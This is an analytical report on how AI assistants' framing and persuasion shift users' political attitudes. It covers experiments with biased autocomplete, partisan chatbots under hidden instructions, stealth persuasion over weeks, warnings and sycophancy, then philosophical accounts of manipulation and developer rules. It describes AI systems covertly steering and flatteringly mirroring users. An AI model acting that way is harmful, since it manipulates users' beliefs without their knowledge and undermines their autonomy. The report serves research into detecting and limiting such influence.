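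The effect size of 0.39 for the chatbots on defence is nearly three times that for the default history summaries, but the two can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The chatbot figure is the difference of 0.433 points divided by the standard deviation of people's changes in attitude, about 1.1 points. The history study used the standard deviation of people's answers, which is usually larger. If answers on defence had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same difference would give a d of about 0.22. The requirement of 105 people therefore applies only to a study that measures attitudes twice and analyses the changes.

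Measuring attitudes both before and after the frame can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. If the earlier answers correlate with the later ones at r, adjusting for them reduces the required sample to 1 − r² of its original size. With r = 0.7, that fraction is 0.51, so the study needs about 410 people per group instead of 800.

The camera design also uses participants efficiently, because the researcher can pool the three safety groups and compare them with the three freedom groups. At 410 people per value, each of the six groups needs only about 137. Comparing either value with the neutral text takes another 410 people who read that text, for a total of about 1,230. But to compare the two values only in answers without a conclusion, the researcher needs 410 people in each of those two groups.

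Adding participants to an experiment does not make up for testing too few issues. Suppose a value frame's true effect varies from one issue to another with a standard deviation of 0.1. An experiment on two issues then has a margin of error of about 0.14 around the average effect, however many people take part. That margin is as large as the effect Shu and colleagues found. With 20 issues, it falls to about 0.04. Each participant can read about two or three of the 20, so the researcher has more material to write and check but does not need more participants.

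## What makes the influence stronger, weaker or lasting

An assistant's emphasis may influence users more when the assistant helps them write a letter than when they skim its answer, and less after they read a warning that it is biased. Researchers have compared conditions like these in experiments with tens of thousands of people. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the model to take a side, so the results concern persuasion by assistants in general. An assessor can use the results to judge when a value frame is most likely to matter, but not how large its effect would be.

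### Writing with the assistant

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests, and could add them to the essay by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments, then wrote without suggestions.

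On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote unaided. Reading the list of arguments had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone don't seem to explain the whole shift. But the suggestions may have received more attention than the list, because they appear in the middle of the sentence a person is writing, while people can skim a list.

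About 30% of the people offered suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes shifted too. This result is less certain than the main one because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the unaided group before they started writing.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the suggestions, this time from GPT-4, while the control group's did not change. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that when a participant typed "In my view", the tool suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. That suggestion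 contains a conclusion, a legal claim and a moral principle, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the principle. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations. People may adjust their attitudes to fit what they wrote, they may infer their attitudes from what they wrote, or the suggested side may come to mind more easily. The first two fit less well with the results for people who accepted no suggestions, although the suggestions could still have influenced the words those people chose. The third resembles the accessibility account of framing and suggests the effect would fade. The experiments measured only short-term effects and were not designed to separate these explanations.

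An experiment in which people only read an assistant's answers could underestimate its influence on people who use it to draft letters to the council.

### Talking to a partisan model

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal or conservative for some participants, while others talked to a neutral version. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, before and after asking the model about them. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed the model's feedback and submitted a final version.

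These are the average changes when the model's politics opposed the participant's, in percentage points of the budget:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education | −5.7* | +5.0* |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6* |
| Veterans | +5.5* | −1.8 |

An asterisk marks a change that differed significantly from the change among people of the same party who talked to the neutral model. All eight changes are in the direction of the model's politics, but only four are significant by this comparison.

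Fisher and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the budget conversations. The three versions of the model used a similar mix of persuasion techniques, with appeals to values among the most common in each, but they framed the budget in clearly different ways. Compared with the neutral model's responses, the conservative model's focused more on security and defence and on health and safety, for instance by mentioning "the safety of our citizens". The liberal model's responses focused more on fairness and equality and on economics, according to the results section, although the paper's discussion lists health and safety instead of fairness.

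This is some of the most direct evidence that when a partisan instruction changes the values an assistant stresses, people's decisions change too. It doesn't show that the frames caused that change, because the models also gave different advice, and 48% of participants asked for the model's opinion on the budget. Someone who moves money to veterans after the assistant recommends it may be following the recommendation rather than the appeal to sacrifice.

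In the opinion task, the neutral model also unexpectedly moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support, and the liberal model moved them no further. An assessor who used the neutral model as the baseline would have concluded that the liberal model had no effect on these topics. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the shift could have come from the neutral model's default framing or from participants learning what the policy was.

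Fisher and colleagues report that people who knew more about AI were slightly less susceptible to a biased model's influence, but the evidence is thin. The result was significant only for Democrats' opinions on conservative topics, with two borderline results in the budget task. The researchers also describe adding AI knowledge as a control variable, which on its own shows whether knowledgeable people changed their minds differently overall, not whether a biased model influenced them less. About 54% of people with a biased model recognised the bias, and they shifted about as much as those who didn't, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

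### Information and emphasis

The largest experiments suggest that an assistant persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, each told to argue for a particular position. They randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. When the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible, conversations moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence increased the shift by 27%, to 10.60 points. Moral reframing, which argues from the other side's values, did significantly worse than the plain instruction to persuade.

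The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experiment's conditions, and 75% among models trained by major developers.

When models gave more information, it was often less accurate. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Still, changing a model's instructions can change how accurate its answers are, as well as what they emphasize.

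In a later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), researchers limited a model to the speed and length of elite human debaters, with messages of about 55 words instead of 294. The model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, from roughly 14 to 10. The researchers assigned the limit at random, so it clearly reduced the model's influence. It is less certain that the drop came from making fewer claims, because the replies were also slower and shorter.

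These findings suggest that value framing explains only a limited part of an assistant's influence. If one answer about street cameras contains ten more claims than another, and the association of 0.30 points per claim is causal, the longer answer would move opinions 3 points more. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a d of 0.12, within the range of 0 to 0.2 that seems plausible for a value frame alone. An assessor who compared a long safety answer with a short privacy answer could easily mistake the effect of extra information for the effect of framing.

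But the 44% describes differences between versions that all argued for a position, not the share of any one person's change of mind. Information and framing also overlap, since an assistant that gives twenty facts about crime and two about privacy is stressing safety through its choice of facts. Two answers with the same number of claims can still differ in emphasis, so an assessor also has to record which consideration each claim supports.

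### Warnings and disclosures

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before writing that the suggestions were biased, and told others immediately afterwards. According to Dolan, neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. Warnings about conversational chatbots have worked better, depending on their content.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold, with instructions not to invent evidence. Before the conversation, a control group read nothing, while another group read a general note that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct this. A third group read that ChatGPT's training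 data leaned towards the party they opposed. A fourth group read this too, along with information about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, in the group that saw the photograph. In the control group, 34.4% of people abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the photograph. People who saw the photograph also wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT.

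Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that didn't mention a political party. It said that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced persuasion by 48%. Adding to the warning which position the model would argue for made no significant difference. The 48% figure is less certain than its margin of error (37% to 60%) suggests. In raw points, the pooled reduction was 2.06, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point shift without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently.

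Telling users that they are talking to an AI seems to do little to weaken its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot increased support for a policy by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one, although nearly everyone remembered the label. The study also reports that disclosing an intention to persuade reduces persuasion.

| Study | What people learned | Setting | Reduction in persuasion |
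| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The suggestions are biased | Autocomplete | None found |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | This is an AI | Conversation | None found |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may be biased in general | Conversation | None found |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Its training data favour the other party | Conversation | 23% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, plus Altman's political ties | Conversation | 28% |
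| Orchinik and Rand | People can prompt AI to persuade | Conversation | 48% |

The content of the warnings may explain part of the difference. The successful ones gave people a reason to suspect the assistant's motives or loyalties. The general note in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment called AI systems "helpful tools" and mentioned that developers try to correct their biases. Science News compares the autocomplete warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Either message could lead readers to expect occasional errors rather than an attempt to change their minds.

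Whether a warning works may also depend on the task. In a conversation, the user can answer the assistant's claims, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did. Autocomplete instead suggests a claim as the next words of the user's own essay. If people change their attitudes to fit what they have written, distrusting the source won't undo the change. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might have to appear alongside each suggestion to work.

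The second autocomplete experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the warning, because it divided 1,097 people among several groups and four topics. A direct test would show people the same warning before they used either an autocomplete tool or a chatbot, with both tools promoting the same position.

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tried something closer to disclosing a value frame. They asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and showed its answers as charts to some of the 149 Indian and American participants. Participants then wrote about subjects such as a favourite food or holiday, with autocomplete suggestions from the same model. Without the charts, AI-written text made up 36% of the average essay. The share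 was about 20% lower in relative terms across the three groups that saw the charts, but the reduction was significant in only one, where the share fell to 24%. The test treated each person's two essays as independent, which makes a result look more certain than it is. Comparing the model's values with the participant's own did not reduce the share further.

Gao and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that warnings about autocomplete failed. People can use fewer of an assistant's words and still be influenced by them, as Williams-Ceci's participants who accepted no suggestions were. Most of the suggestions in Gao and colleagues' experiment were also neutral towards the values in the charts, so there was little value framing to resist.

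Successful warnings also have a drawback. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot argued for the economists' view, and the warning left more people with their misconceptions. An effective warning about value framing could likewise make users discount a good argument about privacy along with a slanted one.

### Flattery and matched values

An assistant can also make its message more welcome by agreeing with the user. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference instead of choosing one. AI search results gave information biased for or against the system, in a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. The biased information strongly affected attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own. Both effects were weaker among people who had already come across ranked-choice voting, which is consistent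 with frames mattering most on unfamiliar topics.

People who already trusted AI were less swayed by the biased information, while those who tended to believe that machines have superior judgment were more swayed. The first result is surprising because Druckman's experiments with human sources suggest that trusting users would respond most. Assessors should therefore ask separately whether users trust a particular assistant and whether they think machines are impartial.

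An assistant can flatter a user without matching their values, for example by praising a question about cameras and then writing about privacy when the user cares only about safety. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to testing value match in their 2025 experiments. They tried moral reframing, gave some models a participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, political party and similar details. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and never more than 1 point.

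This is evidence against large gains from tailoring in general, but weaker evidence about matching values. The researchers didn't measure participants' values, so the models had to guess them. If wrong guesses backfire, as some did in Reinero and colleagues' climate experiments, the effects of right and wrong guesses could nearly cancel out. Moral reframing may also have done badly because it left less room for facts. A proper test would measure people's values first, then vary only the value in the answers they read, as in the camera experiment.

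### From a small average shift to a vote

Even a small average effect could matter if many people are close to changing sides. Suppose a city of one million voters holds a referendum on street cameras. Without the assistant, the proposal would lose 490,000 to 510,000, so it needs 10,001 voters to switch to pass. Suppose too that voters' support follows a bell curve, that everyone above a certain point votes yes, and that the assistant moves each of its users towards yes by the same amount.

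| Shift (d) | Users voting yes | Votes gained if everyone uses the assistant | Votes gained if 8% use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 49.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 51.0% | 19,900 | 1,600 |
| 0.10 | 53.0% | 39,900 | 3,200 |
| 0.20 | 56.9% | 79,400 | 6,400 |

If everyone used the assistant, a shift of 0.05 would reverse the result. If only 8% did, the share of US adults who told Pew they used chatbots for election information, a shift of 0.20 would not be enough, and it would take about 0.32. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the autocomplete study, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That is true of a very close race, but those people have to use the assistant for the issue in question and be near the dividing line.

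The example also assumes that all users' attitudes shift in the same direction and that these shifts change how they vote. If the assistant mirrored users' views, their attitudes might shift in different directions.

### Whether repeated answers add up

The effect of a single conversation fades, but not always completely. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the 2026 experiments again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size.

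How much the influence of repeated answers adds up depends on how much of each effect remains when the next answer arrives. Suppose 40% of each effect survives a month and every answer has the same initial effect. For someone who reads one slanted answer a month, the total effect approaches 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1.67 times that of a single answer. With one answer a week, about 81% survives until the next, and the total approaches about five times the single effect. These totals may be too high, because by the tenth answer the user has probably heard the argument and is less likely to be moved by it. But some of the effect may last longer than this formula assumes, since a steady loss of 60% a month would leave only 1% after five months, and about one-seventh remained in the later study.

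*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether repeated persuasion during everyday chatbot use changes people's views. The researchers built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

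Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert effect was 1 percentage point and the open effect was 21. The covert effect did not clearly grow across the weekly surveys.

The covert argument may have had less effect than the open conversation mainly because people seldom encountered it. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Even among people who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was about 0.068, less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open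 conversation.

Timing explains some of the remaining gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some participants had last read a covert argument weeks before measurement. If 40% of the open conversation's effect remained after a month, it would be about 0.14, only twice the covert effect on those reached. The covert effect was also larger for people who had an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours (0.099) than for people who had one in the last week (0.059). Velez and colleagues caution that these groups were not random, but the pattern fits an effect that fades.

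In a smaller test on the same platform, chatbots gave some participants a favourable view of social media and others a balanced account of its pros and cons. All participants had an incentive to discuss the subject. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This test is closer to slanted framing than a test of open argument would be, although the two versions presumably also made different points.

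Unlike covert persuasion about basic income, an assistant's habitual value frame needs no special opening, because it can appear in any answer on a relevant subject. An assistant could stress safety when people ask about cameras, medicines and children's phones, and a user might see that emphasis every day. Participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment encountered the persuasion about two or three times in eight weeks, so the results provide little evidence about daily exposure. Users might also notice a constant emphasis and turn to other sources. Even the experiment's restrained covert persuasion made people slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it (0.113 standard deviations on both measures), though they did not use it measurably less during the experiment.

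Other sources could cancel the effect, as conversations with people who had read the opposite article did in Druckman and Nelson's experiment. Velez and colleagues' participants presumably kept reading the news and talking to friends, so the 0.034 estimate already includes any influence from those sources. But the experiment didn't vary participants' exposure to them, and few Americans were arguing about basic income at the time. To measure how much other sources cancel the effect, a researcher could randomly assign some of an assistant's regular users to read the opposing frame elsewhere between conversations.

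## Where legitimate persuasion ends and manipulation begins

The size of an effect does not determine whether it is legitimate. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, open persuasion moved attitudes much further than covert persuasion, yet many people would object more to the covert version. An assessor who finds that an assistant's framing influences users still has to judge whether it wrongs them before calling it manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and default framing is especially hard to classify because nobody intends it.

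### Four cases

Each of these invented cases concerns the street cameras, and every factual claim the assistant makes is accurate.

- Requested argument: a user preparing for a debate asks for the best case for the cameras, and the assistant writes one about safety.
- Default emphasis: users ask neutral questions about the cameras, and the assistant stresses safety in most of its answers, although nobody told it to.
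- Covert steering: a company that sells cameras runs an assistant called "Ask Your City". Its standing instructions, which users cannot see, tell it to stress safety and win support for the cameras.
- Borrowed values: a campaign group runs an assistant on its website and states openly that it wants the cameras. The assistant works out what each user cares about and argues from that. Someone who worries about freedom reads that cameras free people from the fear of theft, and someone who worries about taxes reads that they save police time.

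### Influence the user cannot see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology "to covertly influence another person's decision-making" by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Such influence can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues consider damage to autonomy, a person's ability to decide for themselves, the deeper harm.

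Under one definition, influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what affected their decision. The second condition matters for AI assistants because a user can see that one answer ends with a point about safety, but would have to run an audit to discover that thousands of other answers ended the same way.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk explains why it is attractive to define manipulation as hidden influence. If someone can see how another person is influencing them and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong. If they can see it but have no real choice, the influence is coercion. Defining manipulation by its secrecy distinguishes it from both persuasion and coercion.

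Klenk nevertheless rejects the account, because people can manipulate each other openly. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, from Moti Gorin, an employee competing for a promotion openly tempts a rival, who is a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. Both victims can see what the other person is doing.

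A defender could reply that these are cases of pressure, which is a different wrong from manipulation. But the experiments on chatbots also raise doubts about how much noticing an influence protects people. People who recognised the bias in Fisher and colleagues' models did not seem to resist it any better, whereas warnings about an assistant's motives or loyalties did reduce persuasion. Knowing who wants a slant there may therefore matter more than noticing it.

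### Influence that bypasses reason

Other writers define manipulation by how it works, as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's capacity to reason, as a subliminal image would. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a milder version in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016). He argues that influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate.

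Under this account, the same answer about cameras could be legitimate for a reader who thinks about safety and decides it deserves more weight, but manipulative for one who gives safety more weight only because they have just seen the word. In the second case, the answer has bypassed the reader's reasoning. Nelson and colleagues' evidence against the memory explanation suggests that readers respond more like the first. Equivalency frames look more manipulative, because someone who responds only to the wording has gained no new reason, unless the wording hinted at one.

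The strongest counterexamples to the view that manipulation bypasses reasoning involve good arguments used for bad ends. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Gorin imagines a man who wants a religious acquaintance dead and knows that the acquaintance would see no point in living without God. The man gives the acquaintance arguments against God's existence that he himself considers sound. The acquaintance reasons well at every step, yet the man seems to have manipulated him. The view can also count legitimate persuasion as manipulation. A photograph of a car crash may persuade a driver to wear a seat belt without offering any argument, but the fear it causes fits the danger.

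### Standards for belief and emotion

Robert Noggle argues in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should fit the evidence, for example, and fear should fit the danger. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to lead them away from these standards. This seems to extend naturally to value frames, since a person can also give a consideration more or less weight than it deserves.

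Noggle judges an attempt at influence by the influencer's own standards. A campaigner who stresses freedom because she thinks it is the most important issue is persuading people, even if she is wrong. A consultant who writes the same speech while believing freedom is irrelevant is manipulating them. An assessor with only the text could not tell the two apart.

The father in Barnhill's example is a problem for this view because he sincerely thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty. By his own standards he is correcting her emotions, yet the guilt trip still looks manipulative. Barnhill therefore drops the influencer's viewpoint and asks whether the target actually falls short of the right standards, typically in a way that is against the target's interests. That handles the father's case but requires someone to know what the right standards are. Experts can often say how likely a theft is,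 but the city is arguing about how much a resident should care about theft compared with privacy.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulators needn't want their targets to make mistakes. They choose a method because it works, and don't care whether it works by showing the target good reasons. The father repeats his line because it will stop the trip, whether or not it helps his daughter understand New York. The man with the arguments against God's existence also chooses them for their effect, so Klenk's account covers his case, which the bypassing account misses.

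Klenk first called this "careless" influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he dropped the word because it suggested lazy people instead of clever schemers. He gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They choose what to share by how well it signals their loyalty, without trying to give their readers reasons.

Klenk's account may be too broad. A defence lawyer also chooses arguments for their effect on the jury, but the jurors know the lawyer's role and may hear excellent reasons, so most people wouldn't say the lawyer had manipulated them. The account seems more convincing as a description of a bad attitude in the speaker than as proof that the listener has been wronged.

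Defining manipulation as a lack of concern for reasons suits software better than requiring a wish to mislead, because a system can lack that concern without having any wishes. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* classifies influence by whether it is accidental, not by whether anyone intended it, with recommender systems and generative AI in mind.

### The case for value appeals

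Defenders of ordinary politics can object that these accounts make persuasion sound more sinister than it is. A resident who learns that cameras would record where they walk has learned something relevant, and the word "freedom" names why it matters. In *Saving Persuasion* (2006), the political theorist Bryan Garsten argues that speakers who start from what their listeners already believe and feel are respecting the listeners' own judgment. Political argument also requires framing, since a speech that gave every value equal time would be useless to a voter. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), by Jillian Fisher and others, makes a similar point about AI assistants and recommends approximating neutrality instead of promising it.

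This shows that emphasising a value is not manipulative in itself. But the defence depends partly on party labels and opposing speakers, which an assistant's user may not have.

People who argue from values they don't share should also say so openly. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the philosopher John Rawls allowed such arguments, which he called conjecture, only if the speaker was sincere and made this disclosure. Much moral reframing would fail that test because the persuader usually leaves the disclosure out.

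### What the accounts imply for the four cases

| Is it manipulation? | Requested argument | Default emphasis | Covert steering | Borrowed values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence | No | Hard to see, but nobody targets a weakness | Yes, if it exploits a weakness and stays hidden | Yes, if the tailoring exploits a weakness and stays hidden |
| Bypassing reason | No | Only if users are swayed without weighing the value | Usually, since users can't weigh the sponsor's interest | Only if the appeal replaces reasoning |
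| Noggle's standards | No | No, because nobody tries to mislead | Yes, unless the company sincerely gives safety that weight | Yes, unless the campaign sincerely believes each argument |
| Klenk's indifference | No | Depends on why the emphasis is there | Yes | Yes, if the campaign picks values only for their effect |

Under all four accounts, giving the user the requested argument is not manipulation, because the user chose the side and knows that the answer is one-sided. The user could still manipulate someone else with it, for example by posting it under an invented resident's name.

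Covert steering is the closest thing to an agreed case of manipulation. The name "Ask Your City" leads users to think the city is informing them, when a camera seller wrote the instructions. Users who knew this would have a reason to be more sceptical. The company might reply that it sincerely believes in safety or that its arguments are good, but the name would still mislead users about who is informing them.

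In the borrowed-values case, the campaign is open about its aim, so whether it is manipulating users depends on whether it would stand by all its arguments if users compared them. If cameras do reduce fear and save police time, telling each user about the benefit they care about is much like good teaching. But if the assistant tells one user that freedom matters most and another that safety outweighs freedom, the campaign can't sincerely believe both.

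The accounts differ most over default emphasis. On Klenk's account, an emphasis on safety looks like an accident if the model picked it up from its training text, where articles about cameras often discuss crime. The same emphasis is harder to excuse if it grew stronger in later training because people rated reassuring answers highly, since that training kept whatever won approval, whether or not it gave users good reasons. If an audit revealed the emphasis and the developer left it alone, then someone knows about the influence and has decided that it doesn't matter.

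Klenk himself doubts that hiding an influence unintentionally makes it manipulation. It seems better to call an emphasis manipulation only when somebody responsible for it knows about it and keeps it without a good reason. A shopkeeper whose scale overcharges customers isn't cheating them unless he knows and keeps using it, but they lose money either way, and he should have checked the scale. Druckman's standard is whether the best available information would have produced the same preference. It doesn't depend on intent, so an assessor can report that a default emphasis harms users without accusing anyone of manipulation.

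### Comparing an assistant with a deliberative poll

Motives and mental processes are hard to observe. *DeliberationBench* instead compares an assistant's influence on opinion with that of a deliberative poll, a procedure that many people consider fair. In these polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, a random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and give their views again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a good way to change one's mind about it.

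The researchers used four US polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants and 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and chatbots. They then assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of them discussed their topic with the model, which had no instruction to persuade them. The others talked to the model about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

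Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the chatbot conversations. The association was significant for the proposals on US politics (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). It was not significant among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), but that group was only a third as large. A significant result in only one group also doesn't establish that the two groups differ.

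The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was practically unchanged (+0.03) after the chatbot conversations. The researchers suggest that sycophancy could be responsible, but they did not test this. If they are right, an assistant that mirrors each user's values may remove one of the benefits of talking to people who disagree.

The main objection is that two processes can move opinion in the same direction without being equally fair. Suppose a deliberative poll lowered support for the street cameras by half a point after participants had weighed thefts, costs and privacy. An assistant that mentioned only privacy might produce the same change. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, concede that models could move people in the "right" direction by using faulty arguments or presenting only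 one side. They therefore recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and of how fairly models represent different views.

A correlation can also miss a constant lean. Suppose three proposals would each raise public spending, and a poll changes support for them by +1.0, 0 and −1.0 points. If an assistant changes support by +1.3, +0.3 and −0.7, the correlation between the two sets of changes is perfect, even though the assistant moved opinion 0.3 points further towards spending on every proposal. The six models' very similar effects on opinion, which Kroner Dale and colleagues find encouraging, could also result from a shared slant.

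Moving users away from the poll results isn't always a fault either. An assistant might do so because it has information missing from the briefing, and since the briefing's writers had to choose what to include, the baseline problem returns. Facts can also change after a poll, which is why the researchers excluded immigration. *DeliberationBench* is most useful for identifying conversations that need review. If an assistant consistently moves users against the polls, someone should read the conversations, but a positive correlation with the polls doesn't show that its framing is legitimate.

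Kroner Dale and colleagues also plan to screen new models with simulated users, and to run human experiments only when the simulation produces an unusual result. They intend to validate the simulation on experimental data first, which matters because Feroz and Kunst's simulated readers did not match real ones.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, forbade the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" and gave "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as one form of steering. By default, the assistant also had to take an objective point of view and give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

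Two of the bad answers in that document use value frames. In one, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, and the assistant recommends adoption on ethical, environmental and social grounds. In the other, a user asks whether it is acceptable to celebrate Independence Day, and the assistant fills its answer with talk of justice and equity. Nobody instructs the assistant to emphasize these values, so OpenAI evidently regards unrequested value emphasis as a fault whether or not it is intended. But the standard of proportion is hard to apply to values, because evidence can't establish how much of an answer privacy deserves, though it can support a claim about thefts.

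OpenAI gave operators more freedom. In another example, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the assistant complies. OpenAI acknowledged that the user may not know about the instruction, but said it generally allows developers "broad latitude". It applied a stricter standard to ChatGPT and prohibited some intentional deception in its usage policies. It also ruled out any use of its models for "manipulation", but didn't define the term in that commitment, and the camera company's instructions may or may not qualify. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* justifies the general approach by arguing that if models obeyed only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

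OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a revision organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should still be objective by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. This counts against mirroring a user's politics by default. It probably doesn't prevent the campaign group from telling its assistant to tailor arguments, because that is an explicit instruction.

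Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found the ban on manipulation and the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. He quotes a new passage warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". He also describes new guidance on using what the model knows about a user, where possible "silently or naturally". This is helpful when the model remembers a food allergy, but a user could not easily notice if it silently adjusted the values in a political answer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

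Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is closer to the philosophers' accounts. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or "bypass someone's rational agency", and allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant. It also states that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. It does not count arguing a side at a user's request as dishonest.

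Anthropic lets operators restrict and adjust Claude, but not turn it against its users' basic interests. Covertly steering users towards a harmful purchase would clearly break that rule. It is less clear whether steering them towards a view on street cameras would, because users may not agree on which outcome is in their interest. The constitution's ban on deception covers false impressions that Claude creates intentionally through "selective framings", so emphasis that Claude adopts by default probably falls outside it. Anthropic separately expects Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, and that expectation does apply. Like OpenAI, Anthropic does not specify how an assessor should measure balance between values.

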